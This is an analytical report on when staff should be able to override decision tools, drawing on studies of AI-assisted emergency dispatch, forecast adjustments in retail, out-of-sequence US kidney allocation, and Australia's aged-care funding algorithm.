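For their September 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang searched six databases for studies from January 2021 onwards. They found 18, of which only the trials in Copenhagen and Sweden were randomised. They rated the Swedish trial as having a high risk of bias and had some concerns about the Copenhagen trial. Eleven studies built a model and tested it on past records, but none tested its model on independent data from elsewhere or checked whether predicted risks matched actual ones. Three more used simulated calls or written scenarios, and the remaining two looked back at the performance of a cardiac-arrest model already in use.

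Several of the studies compare a model with people, but the comparisons rarely show what happens when people use the model.

| Task | People alone | People with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising arrests that the model had detected (Blomberg and colleagues) | 90.5% | 93.1% | 100%, because only detected arrests counted |
| Sending the ambulance to the sicker patient (Spangler and colleagues) | 62.5% | 68.3% | 72.2% (estimated) |
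| Assigning urgency, compared with call-centre specialists (reported by Lee and colleagues) | 47.6% | Not reported | 60.8% |
| Classifying calls, compared with dispatchers (reported by Lee and colleagues) | 76.8% | Not reported | 75.0% |

Overall accuracy is not enough to compare the model with call-centre specialists. The model gave too high a priority to 31.1 per cent of cases, compared with 45.7 per cent for the specialists. But it gave too low a priority to 8.1 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for the specialists. It avoided about ten unnecessary urgent responses for every additional patient it underrated. Whether that is an improvement again depends on the relative harm of the two errors.

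In *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 417 studies and concluded that AI should not replace clinicians in hospital triage, because human triage still did better in retrospective studies on key outcomes such as mortality and life-saving interventions. They also describe a randomised trial in which 50 doctors assessed standardised written cases of chest pain. The doctors' decisions became more accurate when they could revise them after seeing recommendations from the language model GPT-4. The written cases left out parts of real triage, such as the waiting room and the telephone. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and much stronger models have followed, so neither finding is a reliable guide to current systems.

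People catch more of an AI's errors when they have more time. Domfeh and Dancy (2025), in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, describe experiments by Rastogi and colleagues on how people anchor on an AI's answer. Participants disagreed with 48 per cent of the AI's incorrect predictions when they had 10 seconds, and with 67 per cent when they had 25 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues then gave people more time when the AI's confidence was low and less when it was high. Combined with explanations, this reduced anchoring further and improved the joint accuracy of people and AI. The experiments were not conducted in real emergencies, but they suggest that a bed manager who keeps up with her list by spending less time on each recommendation will catch fewer errors.

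Lee and colleagues recommend that dispatchers keep the final decision and the authority to override. That is reasonable while so few tools have been independently tested, but it is not a finding of the studies they reviewed. The Swedish trial is the clearest evidence on the effect of overrides, and it suggests that they made decisions worse in the cases it covered.

### When people follow a protocol they don't believe

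A low override rate can have causes other than automation bias. *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* (Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 dispatchers at the emergency medical call centre in Oslo, which uses the same national guideline that the Norwegian survey asked about. Dispatchers work down a card of symptoms from the most urgent to the least until one matches, and the match determines the response. The guideline is a rules-based tool for trained nurses and paramedics, designed to leave room for their judgement.

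Many of the dispatchers said they applied the protocol to the letter, even when this meant sending an ambulance they thought the patient didn't need. They had learned in training that they would face a complaint at some point, and would be within acceptable limits if they followed it. One called the protocol "your lifeline". Another recalled a supervisor saying that dispatchers get no credit for not sending an ambulance.

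In an earlier study at the same centre, dispatchers identified 77 per cent of strokes, but only 16 per cent of the patients they suspected of having a stroke had one. That 16 per cent is close to the 17.8 per cent of Copenhagen's alerts that were correct. The settings differ too much for a strict comparison, but complaints procedures may have more influence than accuracy on whether staff follow a tool.

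These dispatchers disagreed with the protocol and followed it anyway, so training them to be more sceptical would achieve little. The centre would instead have to change what happens to someone who overrides the protocol for a good reason and turns out to be wrong. The same applies to a learned model, because the fear of overriding comes from the complaints procedure, not the tool's design.

The dispatchers also had little chance to learn which of their judgements were sound, because they rarely found out what had been wrong with a patient. The centre used to review real calls with each dispatcher once a year, but it had recently stopped because of the workload and the need to train new staff. Jamtli and colleagues suggest AI support for patients with vague symptoms. Without feedback, though, a dispatcher would be no better able to judge the AI's advice than the card's.

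The rules that staff follow can make a large difference to their decisions. *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* describes a Swedish simulation in which 53 call-takers handled calls from trained actors. They assigned the right priority to 54.0 per cent of calls with an established protocol and 48.0 per cent with a newer prototype. For the most urgent cases, the figures were 82.6 and 54.0 per cent. However, the prototype reduced the share of calls that received too high a priority from 37.9 to 28.6 per cent. A dispatch centre that checked only whether staff followed the protocol would not detect these differences.

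### Adjusted forecasts and orders

Supply planners often change what software proposes. It is easier to check whether they were right, because an organisation can keep both the original and adjusted forecasts and compare them with what people used. Most of this research comes from companies.

People usually adjust a forecast because they know of something that isn't in past data. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov list events that could suddenly change demand, such as interruptions inside or outside the firm or a competitor's actions. Hospital staff might know that a surgeon is leaving or that a nearby clinic will close for repairs.

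Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied how planners at four supply-chain companies adjusted statistical forecasts. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while smaller ones often made it worse. Reductions were more likely to help than increases, perhaps because people sometimes raise forecasts out of optimism. The statistical forecasts in such studies are much simpler than current learned models, which may already account for some of what planners used to add. Small adjustments still seem likely to help less than large ones, because planners often make them without a particular fact in mind.

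*Against Your Better Judgment?*, which draws on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, concludes that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they limited such adjustments. Forecasts that people make alone can also be poor. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) collected sales forecasts from more than 6,000 US firms over five years and rewarded accuracy. The forecasts were still biased and overconfident, with predictable errors, especially at smaller firms.

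A more accurate forecast is useful only if it leads to better decisions. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment run by a car parts retailer in which merchants, the staff responsible for product ranges, could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent.

But the average combines opposite effects. The merchants' overrides increased profitability for products in the growth stage, when sales are still rising, and reduced it for mature and declining products. This fits the idea that people's judgment helps when there is little sales history. An established part has years of sales data, so a merchant who overrides the tool is probably reacting to noise.

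*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes a later experiment in which people intervened at an earlier stage. Merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to decide what to stock. Profitability was 4.92 per cent higher on average than with automation alone. The experiment covered 24 merchants and 17,476 products, according to its web appendix. Only 521 of the products were in the growth stage, so the gain probably did not come from new products alone.

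Because these were separate experiments, we can't attribute the whole difference between their results to where people intervened. But where they intervened plausibly matters, since a merchant may know that demand for a part will rise without being good at converting that knowledge into stock levels for hundreds of shops. In the earlier example of a hospital that expects to need 40 beds, a manager who knows about a marathon next Sunday could raise the forecast to 43 and let the stocking rule add the safety margin. If she changes the final number of beds instead, she may confuse how many beds she expects to need with how much risk she is willing to take.

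People may also need some control before they will use a tool at all. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even very slightly, and that they performed better as a result. Small adjustments often reduce accuracy, but staff who adjust a good forecast may still do much better than staff who ignore it. There is less reason to let staff fine-tune a forecast that feeds the hospital's planning every night whatever they think of it.

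Staff can also take time to start using their discretion. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports on a pharmacy chain that let local managers set prices. The managers began doing so only after two months, and then tended to raise the prices of expensive drugs. The study covered prices, not stock, but a hospital that evaluated a new override power after six weeks could similarly find no effect because nobody had used it yet.

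No comparable field experiment on hospital supplies or staff rosters seems to have appeared by late 2026. The retail results apply only partly to hospitals. A retailer can measure every error in lost profit, such as a missed sale when it runs out of brake pads, but a hospital has to choose how to weigh a shortage against an expired drug. Like retailers, hospitals stock some products with short histories, such as a new implant, and others with long ones, such as gloves. It would be reasonable to let staff adjust the implant forecast freely and to ask for a reason before they change the glove forecast.

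### When an override helps

An override is easiest to justify when someone knows a fact the tool lacks. Even then, rejecting recommendations one by one may be the worst way to use that fact. If two nurses call in sick, the bed manager could enter their ward's reduced capacity once and let the tool recalculate, as the merchants did with their forecasts, rather than refuse every patient the tool proposes for that ward throughout the night.

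Rare events can still provide plenty of examples for a model to learn from. Cardiac arrests made up only 0.7 per cent of the Copenhagen calls, but that was over 1,100 arrests in 16 months, and the model detected more of them than dispatchers did. The case for human authority is stronger when almost nothing similar has happened before, as when a hospital loses its water supply or a new variant changes how many infected people need a bed. A trial of overrides in such events would have too few cases to prove much, so the argument depends on the tool's lack of relevant data rather than on proof that people decide well.

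For forecasts, the size of the change is a useful filter. Past errors in the 40-bed forecast had a standard deviation of 6. If a manager changes the forecast to 42 because the week feels busy, that is well within the usual error, and she probably has no information behind it. If she changes it to 55 because the neighbouring hospital is closing its emergency department on Monday, she has a specific reason that others can check. A hospital could ignore changes below a set size and require a written reason for the rest. Large changes also do more damage when wrong, so a second person should check the reason before the hospital moves staff.

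When staff give reasons for their overrides, reviewers can also find out which kinds of override to keep. For example, if staff overrode 80 recommendations in a month and chose a reason each time, a reviewer could later judge how many overrides were right for each reason.

| Reason | Overrides | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward short of staff | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Patient sicker than the record suggests | 40 | 8 | 20% |
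| Other | 15 | 2 | 13% |

If a system error does five times as much harm as a mistaken override, overrides are worth allowing when more than one in six, or about 17 per cent, are right. Those for short staffing are clearly worthwhile, and they also point to data the tool should receive. Those based on a patient's condition are only just worthwhile, since eight of 40 were right, and with so few cases the true share could easily be below 17 per cent. The hospital might give the staff who make them more time and some feedback before removing their power to override, especially if a few of the eight correct overrides prevented serious harm.

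"Other" needs attention even though it is the smallest group. In the Norwegian survey of emergency calls, operators filed 20 per cent of all contacts under "unresolved problem", ranging from 10 per cent at one centre to 42 per cent at another. At the centre with 42 per cent, the codes would do little to explain why people departed from the guideline. Someone at the hospital should therefore read the entries under "other" every month and give the common ones their own codes.

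## What happens when people override an allocation list often?

A vague reason such as "other" can hide why people override a list, across a whole country as well as in one call centre. In the United States, a computer system ranks the patients who could receive each donated organ. By 2024 nearly one organ in five went to someone outside that order, and the recorded reasons seldom explained why. The ranking comes from a rules-based algorithm, not machine learning, so the case doesn't show how well a learned model would rank patients. It is still relevant to how people override rankings, because they would have the same motives and the same codes to choose from if a model had produced the list.

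### How the list works

When a donor dies, one of 55 regional *organ procurement organisations* recovers the organs and enters their details into the national system, which produces a *match run*, a list of suitable patients in order of priority. According to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026), the organisation then offers the organ for the first patient on the list, and that patient's transplant team must quickly accept or refuse it before the offer moves on to the next patient's hospital.

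The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which works under federal oversight, writes the allocation rules. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order for kidneys depends mainly on waiting time. Children, patients who live closer and patients whose immune systems would attack most donated kidneys also get some priority. About 90,000 people are waiting for a kidney.

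A hospital that refuses an offer is using the system as intended. In *allocation out of sequence*, the procurement organisation's staff stop making offers in order and take the organ to a hospital they expect to accept it. They enter a *bypass code* for the patients they skip. The hospital may then give the organ to any of its own patients, whatever their rank. Hospitals higher up the list may never learn that a kidney was available.

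People therefore override the ranking twice, first in choosing the hospital and then in choosing the patient. The need for speed might justify going straight to a willing hospital. It is a much weaker reason to let that hospital pick any patient, since its staff could usually start with their own highest-ranked patient and lose little time.

### From rare exception to one organ in five

The share of organs allocated out of sequence rose from about 1 per cent in 2019 to about 18 per cent in 2024, according to *AOOS Workgroup Update* (Wilkerson, 2025), a letter from the chair of the OPTN's working group on the practice. Yu and colleagues studied kidneys, using national transplant records from 2020 to 2024. In 2024, 4,595 kidneys were allocated out of sequence, or 22.6 per cent of all kidney transplants from deceased donors.

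The study mainly examined pairs of kidneys from the same donor, where one went to a patient in sequence and the other did not. The last three rows of the table cover only those pairs.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kidneys transplanted out of sequence | 328 | 789 | 2,089 | 3,489 | 4,595 |
| Median list position at which staff left the list | 393 | 66 | 46 | 27 | 28 |
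| Median number of hospitals offered the kidney before that | 14 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Procurement organisations that did this | 15 | 46 | 56 | 55 | 56 |

The figure fell from 393 to 28, well below position 100, where a kidney first counts as hard to place under a common definition. Most of the fall came in 2021, when the number of hospitals that got an offer hardly changed. In March of that year, the OPTN replaced local service areas with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. The new rules probably mixed patients from different hospitals more closely on the list, so staff reached 13 hospitals after far fewer patients. The 2020 figure also comes from only 97 kidneys. Staff used to give up after 14 hospitals and now give up after ten, which is a real but much smaller change.

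### Does skipping prevent waste?

People who defend skipping the list usually argue that a kidney deteriorates on ice while one hospital after another refuses it. *Fixing a Mismatch*, a paper on matching older kidneys to older patients, argues that skipping the list makes moral sense if staff do it appropriately. It says most surgeons would rather transplant an older kidney locally than wait hours for distant hospitals to decline it. The OPTN also defended the practice in its reply to a federal directive, describing it as an attempt to use more organs in a system that could not handle increasingly complex donors.

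Procurement organisations also have a strong motive to avoid wasting organs. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies them, rates them partly on how many organs are transplanted, and those with poor ratings can lose their territory. Discarding a kidney counts against an organisation, but having it transplanted counts in its favour even if 400 patients on the list were skipped.

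Whether skipping is worthwhile depends heavily on when staff do it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that hospitals have refused 100 kidneys so often that 60 will go to waste if staff keep to the list, but only 30 if they skip. Skipping gives 30 more people a kidney, while up to 40 who would have received one in turn lose it to someone else, or up to about 1.3 for each extra transplant. Now suppose staff leave the list early, when only five of the 100 kidneys would have gone to waste, and skipping cuts this to three. Two more people get a kidney and up to 95 lose theirs, or nearly 50 for each extra transplant.

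The national figures give the defence little support. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, a public page about the practice, reports that the share of unused organs rose along with skipping. That doesn't prove skipping failed to help, because organisations were also recovering more organs from older and sicker donors, which would raise both figures. A study the OPTN cites in its reply found that the organisations that skipped most also handled more low-quality kidneys.

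Comparing two kidneys from the same donor removes much of this difficulty, since both share the donor's age and medical history. In 4,313 pairs, one kidney was allocated in list order and the other was not. Typically, a hospital accepted the in-sequence kidney for the patient at position 9, so at least one hospital near the top of the list was willing to use that donor's organs. Yet in 2024 only 14.8 per cent of the other kidneys went to the same hospital. Some of the kidneys allocated out of sequence were also very good, as 11 per cent of the pairs were in the best fifth on the standard quality score.

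The other kidney also travelled further (a median of 164 nautical miles, against 122) and spent longer on ice (24.1 hours, against 19.4). Yu and colleagues treat this as evidence against the claim that leaving the list is efficient, and attribute it partly to the choice of a different hospital. But kidneys that went out of sequence to the same hospital still spent 23.7 hours on ice. Some of the delay may be time staff had already spent on refusals before leaving the list.

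Two kidneys from one donor can also differ. Of those that went out of sequence, 58 per cent were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be harder to transplant. The national data don't record damage to a single kidney, and a hospital that has taken one risky kidney may not want another. The pairs account for only 38 per cent of out-of-sequence transplants, and the study left out kidneys that nobody transplanted, so it can't show how many more would have gone to waste without skipping. The study gives good reason to doubt that staff skipped early because the donor's kidneys were unusable elsewhere, but we still don't know whether skipping rescues the worst kidneys.

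### Who gained and who lost

Patients who received a kidney out of sequence differed from those who received its pair in the normal order.

| | In sequence | Out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Transplanted before starting dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median time on dialysis, for those who had started | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
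| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |

Skipping patients on the list moved kidneys towards people who had spent less time on dialysis and were better off, with no clear medical gain. After adjustment for recipients' characteristics, the risk of death was 16 per cent lower among people who received kidneys out of sequence, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 30 per cent lower to 2 per cent higher. Results for survival of the transplanted kidney were similar.

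These differences do not prove favouritism. A surgeon with a kidney that has been on ice for 20 hours may reasonably choose a patient who can reach the hospital quickly and is healthy enough to cope if the kidney is slow to start working. Hospitals that accept difficult kidneys may also have wealthier patients to begin with. However, Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports a New York Times finding that favouritism and convenience drove part of the increase. In *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, an interview about the study, Yu (2026) said that some procurement organisations and hospitals regularly deal with each other out of sequence, even when they are far apart.

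The people who lost out are harder to study. A patient at position 29 whose hospital never got an offer received no refusal that she could question. A right of appeal is of little use to her, because she doesn't know that anyone made a decision about her.

### Codes that don't explain

The OPTN treats five bypass codes as signs of allocation out of sequence. Yu and colleagues report how often four codes appeared in about 15 million match records.

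| Code | Times used | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Offer not made due to expedited placement attempt | 13,759,329 | 91% |
| Other, specify (where the text described skipping) | 1,057,286 | 7% |
| Operational reason at the procurement organisation | 271,566 | 2% |
| Donor medical urgency | 3,675 | 0.02% |

Staff most often used the code for trying to place the organ quickly, which describes the override but doesn't explain it. A useful code would state a fact that another person could check, such as "eight hospitals refused" or "18 hours on ice". Only the code for medical urgency comes close to this, and staff used it about once in 4,000 times.

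Researchers have therefore had little data on why kidneys were allocated out of sequence. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* (Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues, 2026) studied three years of transplants at the University of Wisconsin but had no standardised data on the reasons. The codes hospitals use for refusing kidneys have also become vaguer. In the paired cases, the main recorded reason for refusals was donor history before the switch in 2020 and "other" by 2024.

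The codes are even weaker evidence because procurement organisations have 30 days to complete the record of a match run, so staff can enter a reason weeks after the transplant. In its reply to the directive, the OPTN admits that its computer system lacks reliable times for events around the recovery of an organ. A hospital that asks its bed manager for a reason while the patient is still waiting would get better evidence, though asking would take some time.

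Some records were also wrong. In a December 2025 letter to the OPTN, the Health Resources and Services Administration, which oversees the network, described a practice called an "open offer", in which a hospital accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup patient instead (HRSA, 2025). The procurement organisation typically then changes the original patient's "yes" to a "no", so the final record wrongly shows that the hospital turned the organ down for that patient.

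Mid-America Transplant, a procurement organisation, had raised the practice in its own letter that October. When HRSA staff checked the raw data, they found other unexpected changes, such as a "no" that became a "yes" and answers that became bypasses. The final record keeps only the latest answer for each patient, so it does not show these changes.

HRSA accepted that open offers were meant to save time, but open offers also hide overrides from the count. Yu and colleagues warn that their own totals may be too low for a related reason. An allocation system should therefore keep its original output alongside any correction staff make, and the people who monitor overrides should have access to both.

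### The federal response

On 21 February 2025, the US health secretary ordered the OPTN to plan improvements to allocation policy and definitions, plan how to bring members into compliance, be more open about experimental rules for placing organs quickly, and provide a public tool showing how often patients missed organs because of skipping. The directive also called for an audit of the "Other, specify" code. Members of the OPTN's standards committee objected that the audit would miss skipping recorded under more explicit codes, which is a fair point, since the expedited-placement code was 13 times as common.

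The government also rejected the legal basis for much of the practice. A federal regulation lets transplant hospitals redirect an organ that would otherwise go to waste, but the health department advised that it does not give procurement organisations that power. On that reading, their staff had been using the software's bypass codes to redirect organs without authority. Anyone who designs an override should check that the rules allow everyone with access to use it.

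By August 2025 the OPTN had a working definition of allocation out of sequence. The Alliance's *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025) reproduces the notice to members, which defines it as offering, accepting or transplanting an organ in a way that departs from the match run *and* is inconsistent with OPTN policy. A departure that policy allows therefore does not count. Before then, researchers had produced different totals because they lacked a shared definition, and some had to search free-text notes for words such as "aggressive" to find cases.

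HRSA opened a public dashboard the same month, which showed that 15.2 per cent of allocations in June 2025 were out of sequence. It also began producing monthly reports on each organisation. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* uses an invented organisation, but the median it gives across all organisations is real. That median was 15.5 per cent for December 2024 to November 2025. The median was 18.5 per cent for kidneys and 4.9 per cent for hearts.

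Besides the override rate, these reports show the reasons an organisation gives, how many hospitals it tries before leaving the list, and which hospitals receive its out-of-sequence organs. If one hospital gets 6 per cent of those organs but only 3 per cent of the organisation's organs overall, a reviewer knows to start by asking about that hospital. The reports leave out organs that no hospital accepted, so they can't settle the argument about waste.

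The rate of skipping has probably fallen since. The OPTN's summary of its April 2026 board meeting (OPTN, 2026) says early data showed less skipping since 2025, but gives no figure. *Organ Transplant System Sees Reforms and New Safeguards*, an unsigned article, reports a drop of more than half without identifying the data, so it is weak evidence. A confirmed national rate for 2026 is hard to find. Any fall also needs checking against the raw records, since staff who know someone is counting bypasses have a reason to record them as something else.

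It will be hard to tell whether skipping fewer patients on the list leads to more wasted kidneys. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports that kidney donations fell in 2025 as investigators raised concerns about patient safety. A change in the number of kidneys transplanted that year could reflect fewer donors, stricter use of the list, or both.

No binding federal rules on skipping have followed. In January 2026 CMS proposed new conditions for organ procurement organisations and raised allocation out of sequence as a concern that might affect future requirements, according to Hall Render's *Proposed OPO Rule Signals Broad Operational and Compliance Changes* (2026). The rule became final on 3 November 2026. It sets no requirement on skipping and refers instead to the OPTN's dashboard, compliance reports and three draft policies, according to Crowell & Moring's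 *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026). It lets CMS remove an organisation's certification for a single failure, including one in allocation, if that failure creates an imminent threat to health or safety.

CMS also kept the ratings that reward transplants and expects those ratings to open 35 service areas to competition. Procurement organisations are under pressure from one agency to place more organs and from another to follow the list more closely, and better reason codes won't remove that conflict.

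### Turning an override into a rule

Few people involved want to ban skipping entirely. Joel Adler, a transplant surgeon and one of Yu's co-authors, said in the same interview that there is little debate about the need for some rescue pathway, and that the hard part is designing and monitoring it. Some of the good reasons for skipping could be built into the list's rules. *Fixing a Mismatch* suggests giving older kidneys to older patients nearby as part of the normal order, so that surgeons no longer have to skip patients on the list to do this.

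The OPTN's working group has drafted criteria for kidneys that may need faster placement because of clinical or logistical problems. It has also defined an "offer" in a way that requires an electronic record. Some of the group's other work is on hold until the OPTN can change its computer systems.

One procurement organisation has already tried a pathway with set conditions, which Funk, Rigsby and Adams describe in *Early Impact of a Revised Expedited Kidney Allocation Pathway*. When a kidney is at risk of going to waste, staff first offer it to hard-to-match patients at the top of the match run. They then offer it to patients at the ten hospitals in the region with the best record of accepting difficult kidneys, and if necessary to patients at the ten best in the country. The organisation recalculates those records twice a year, so the choice of hospital does not depend on whom its staff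 usually call.

In 2024, under the previous version, hospitals transplanted 42 per cent of the kidneys that entered the pathway. In the first three months of 2025, they transplanted 49 per cent, even though the kidneys they accepted were of lower quality. The median list position of the recipients improved from 385 to 95.5. These are the organisation's own before-and-after figures. They cover a short period with no comparison group, and Funk and colleagues report no statistical test of the rise in the transplant rate. Still, the figures suggest that an organisation can place difficult kidneys while skipping fewer people.

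Hours on ice or the number of hospitals that have refused a kidney would be a better threshold for leaving the list than a fixed list position, because they are more closely tied to the risk of waste. The 2021 reform changed how many hospitals staff reach by position 100. Staff could leave the list once a kidney passes either limit. The hospital that accepts it would still have to offer it to its own patients in order, unless a doctor recorded a medical reason to pass someone over.

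## What happens when nobody may override the algorithm?

In the United States, transplant staff could depart from the order of the organ list by choosing a code. Since 1 November 2025, staff who assess older Australians for home care have had no such option. An algorithm determines how much funding each person gets and how soon, and assessors may not change either result. Like hospital beds, home-care funding is scarce and a public service allocates it by need. The case shows what can happen to mistakes when the people best placed to notice them can't correct them.

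### From interview to funding level

The programme, Support at Home, uses assessment software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An assessor visits or telephones the older person for a structured interview, which can take up to three hours if the person's needs are complex. The assessor enters the answers through a web portal or an app, or writes them on paper and types them in later, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026).

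The software then assigns one of eight funding levels. These range from A$10,731 a year for level 1 to A$78,106 for level 8, according to the April 2026 Hindustan Times explainer *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A second algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money. An assessment delegate, who has the legal power to approve care, issues the decision, and the assessor writes a support plan that fits within it.

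The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom-of-information law, describes three layers in the funding algorithm. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well their needs are already met. The third adds "compounding factors", which make someone's care more complex than that of others with similar abilities. The legal rules spell out the first two layers but not the regression equations in the third.

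*Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a page by Australia's national audit office (ANAO), calls the tool a rules-based algorithm. The department also says the tool uses set rules to turn an assessor's answers into a level, and is not an AI system that makes its own judgement. The department says it built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments, so data still shaped the rules. The case can't show how accurate a learned model would be, but a ban on overrides would leave staff in the same position with either kind of software.

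### How the override disappeared

Assessors could override the tool in a small 2022 trial in which actors played older people, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a report on a Senate hearing. A three-month national trial followed in 2023. In the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove the override, officials told the senators.

Assessors seem to have learned of this much later. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department had promised them an override in its early guidance. The department planned to release the revised assessment manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the change took effect. Under the manual, staff may still depart from the result to recommend residential care or short-term help such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing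 home care. The department made no exception for First Nations people and advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate questionnaires instead.

The department gave two reasons for the change. The first is that the Aged Care Act requires delegates to follow the criteria in the rules, and the rules allow only the level set by the algorithm. This explains why a delegate must accept the result today, but it doesn't justify the restriction, because the government could have written different rules. The second reason is that people with similar needs should get similar funding.

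The department's papers also include a review of the 2023 trial data by the consultancy Taylor Fry. The reviewers thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it affect funding directly. Their opinion relied partly on the possibility that a person would still make the final funding decision, and they did not examine whether the system was good enough to make that decision without one.

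### The case for consistency

Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the Senate hearing that the old system "wasn't working". People with similar clinical needs received very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20 to 25 per cent of home-care packages at level four, the highest level under the old scheme. In some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60 per cent.

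If those areas did not have much sicker populations, their residents were getting a larger share of public money because of their address. When assessors are generous to some people, others wait longer. On 30 June 2026 more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help. An assessor meets the person whose level she might raise but never the people further back in the queue, so even a kind and careful assessor can make the system less fair.

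An invented example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose 100 people all need level 5. Left to their own judgement, assessors put a third of them at level 4, a third at level 5 and a third at level 6, so about 67 people are one level too high or too low. The algorithm puts 90 people at level 5, but places ten people with a rare condition at level 3 because its questions miss what is wrong with them. The assessors' errors add up to about 67 levels and the algorithm's to 20.

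Given these numbers, a government that had to choose between the two should choose the algorithm. But all of the remaining error falls on ten very ill people, and their assessors could probably see the problem. Assessors could remove most of the error by overriding the algorithm only for those ten, but overriding it whenever they liked would bring back the old inconsistency. Consistency is therefore a good reason to limit overrides, but a weaker reason to ban them.

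The department already had some of the means to limit them. The software prompts assessors for a reason when they use the override function, and from 1 November 2025 the department planned to monitor how often each assessment organisation used it. The department set up this monitoring to enforce the ban, but the same records could show which organisations were raising levels unusually often.

The ban also leaves some of the old inconsistency in place. People who already had a package kept it when they moved to Support at Home, because the department considered reassessing everyone impractical. Two people with the same needs can get different funding because one applied earlier. Assessors can still record the same answer differently, and they conduct about 24 per cent of assessments by telephone, where they can't watch someone get out of a chair.

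Ministers also point to A$4 billion that people left unspent under the old scheme as a sign that assessors gave out too much. They may be partly right. But when critics raised the A$1.4 billion underspend in the latest financial year, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed a lack of capacity among care providers. The same shortage could explain some of the older unspent money.

Rae's claim about speed is weaker still. In HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026), he credits the reforms with cutting assessment waits from up to ten months to under one month, but this compares the longest waits under the old system with typical waits under the new one. *Crossbench to Rae* (2026), a letter from members of parliament outside the main parties, gives a median wait of 27 days at the start of 2026, up 22.7 per cent from 2023–24. In any case, letting an assessor record a disagreement would add little time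 to an interview that can last three hours.

### Complaints and requests for review

Liao reports 989 requests for review since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. She calls this a nearly sixfold rise, but the periods differ in length. If the count runs to early June 2026, it covers about seven months, and the monthly rate rose roughly tenfold, from about 14 to about 140.

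The share of people who ask for a review is still small. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, they would have completed about 117,000 in seven months, so the 989 review requests would equal fewer than one for every 100 assessments. This is a rough estimate, because the department does not seem to have published the number of assessments since November 2025.

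By early June the department had finalised 606 of the requests.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not listed | 65 |

Reviewers changed the decision in 22 per cent of all finalised cases, and in 59 per cent of the cases where they either affirmed or changed it. Neither figure is the algorithm's error rate, because people ask for a review when they think something has gone wrong, and a reviewer may change a decision because of a mistake in the answers. The crossbench letter says the tool vastly over-assesses some people's needs, but most people have no reason to challenge a level that is too high, so requests for review provide very little evidence about overpayment.

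The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people deal with the aged care system, reported that requests for information and advocacy rose 50 per cent over three months. Providers and families described people who applied for more care as their health declined and were assigned a lower level. Some may have had an unusually generous level under the old system, so the drop alone doesn't show which assessment was wrong, but it is a good reason for someone to review the case before the new level takes effect.

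Motor neurone disease, which progressively destroys a person's ability to move, was the clearest case. In early June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with the disease. HelloCare (2026) interprets this as an acknowledgement that the tool was failing to identify urgency when someone's condition was deteriorating fast. A separate pathway helps only people whose diagnosis officials have listed, not those with other diseases that progress just as quickly.

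### Why a review is not an override

A review, unlike an override, comes after the decision, and only if someone asks for it. There are now several ways around the Australian algorithm, but none restores the assessor's power to override it.

| Route | Who starts it | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Assessor or delegate | Before the decision | Residential and short-term care only, since November 2025 |
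| Correction | Delegate | Within 42 days of the decision | Errors in the assessment |
| Internal review | Older person or registered supporter | Within 28 days of receiving the decision | The decision on funding level |
| Escalation, promised in July 2026 | Assessment organisation | After the algorithm's result | A small number of complex cases |

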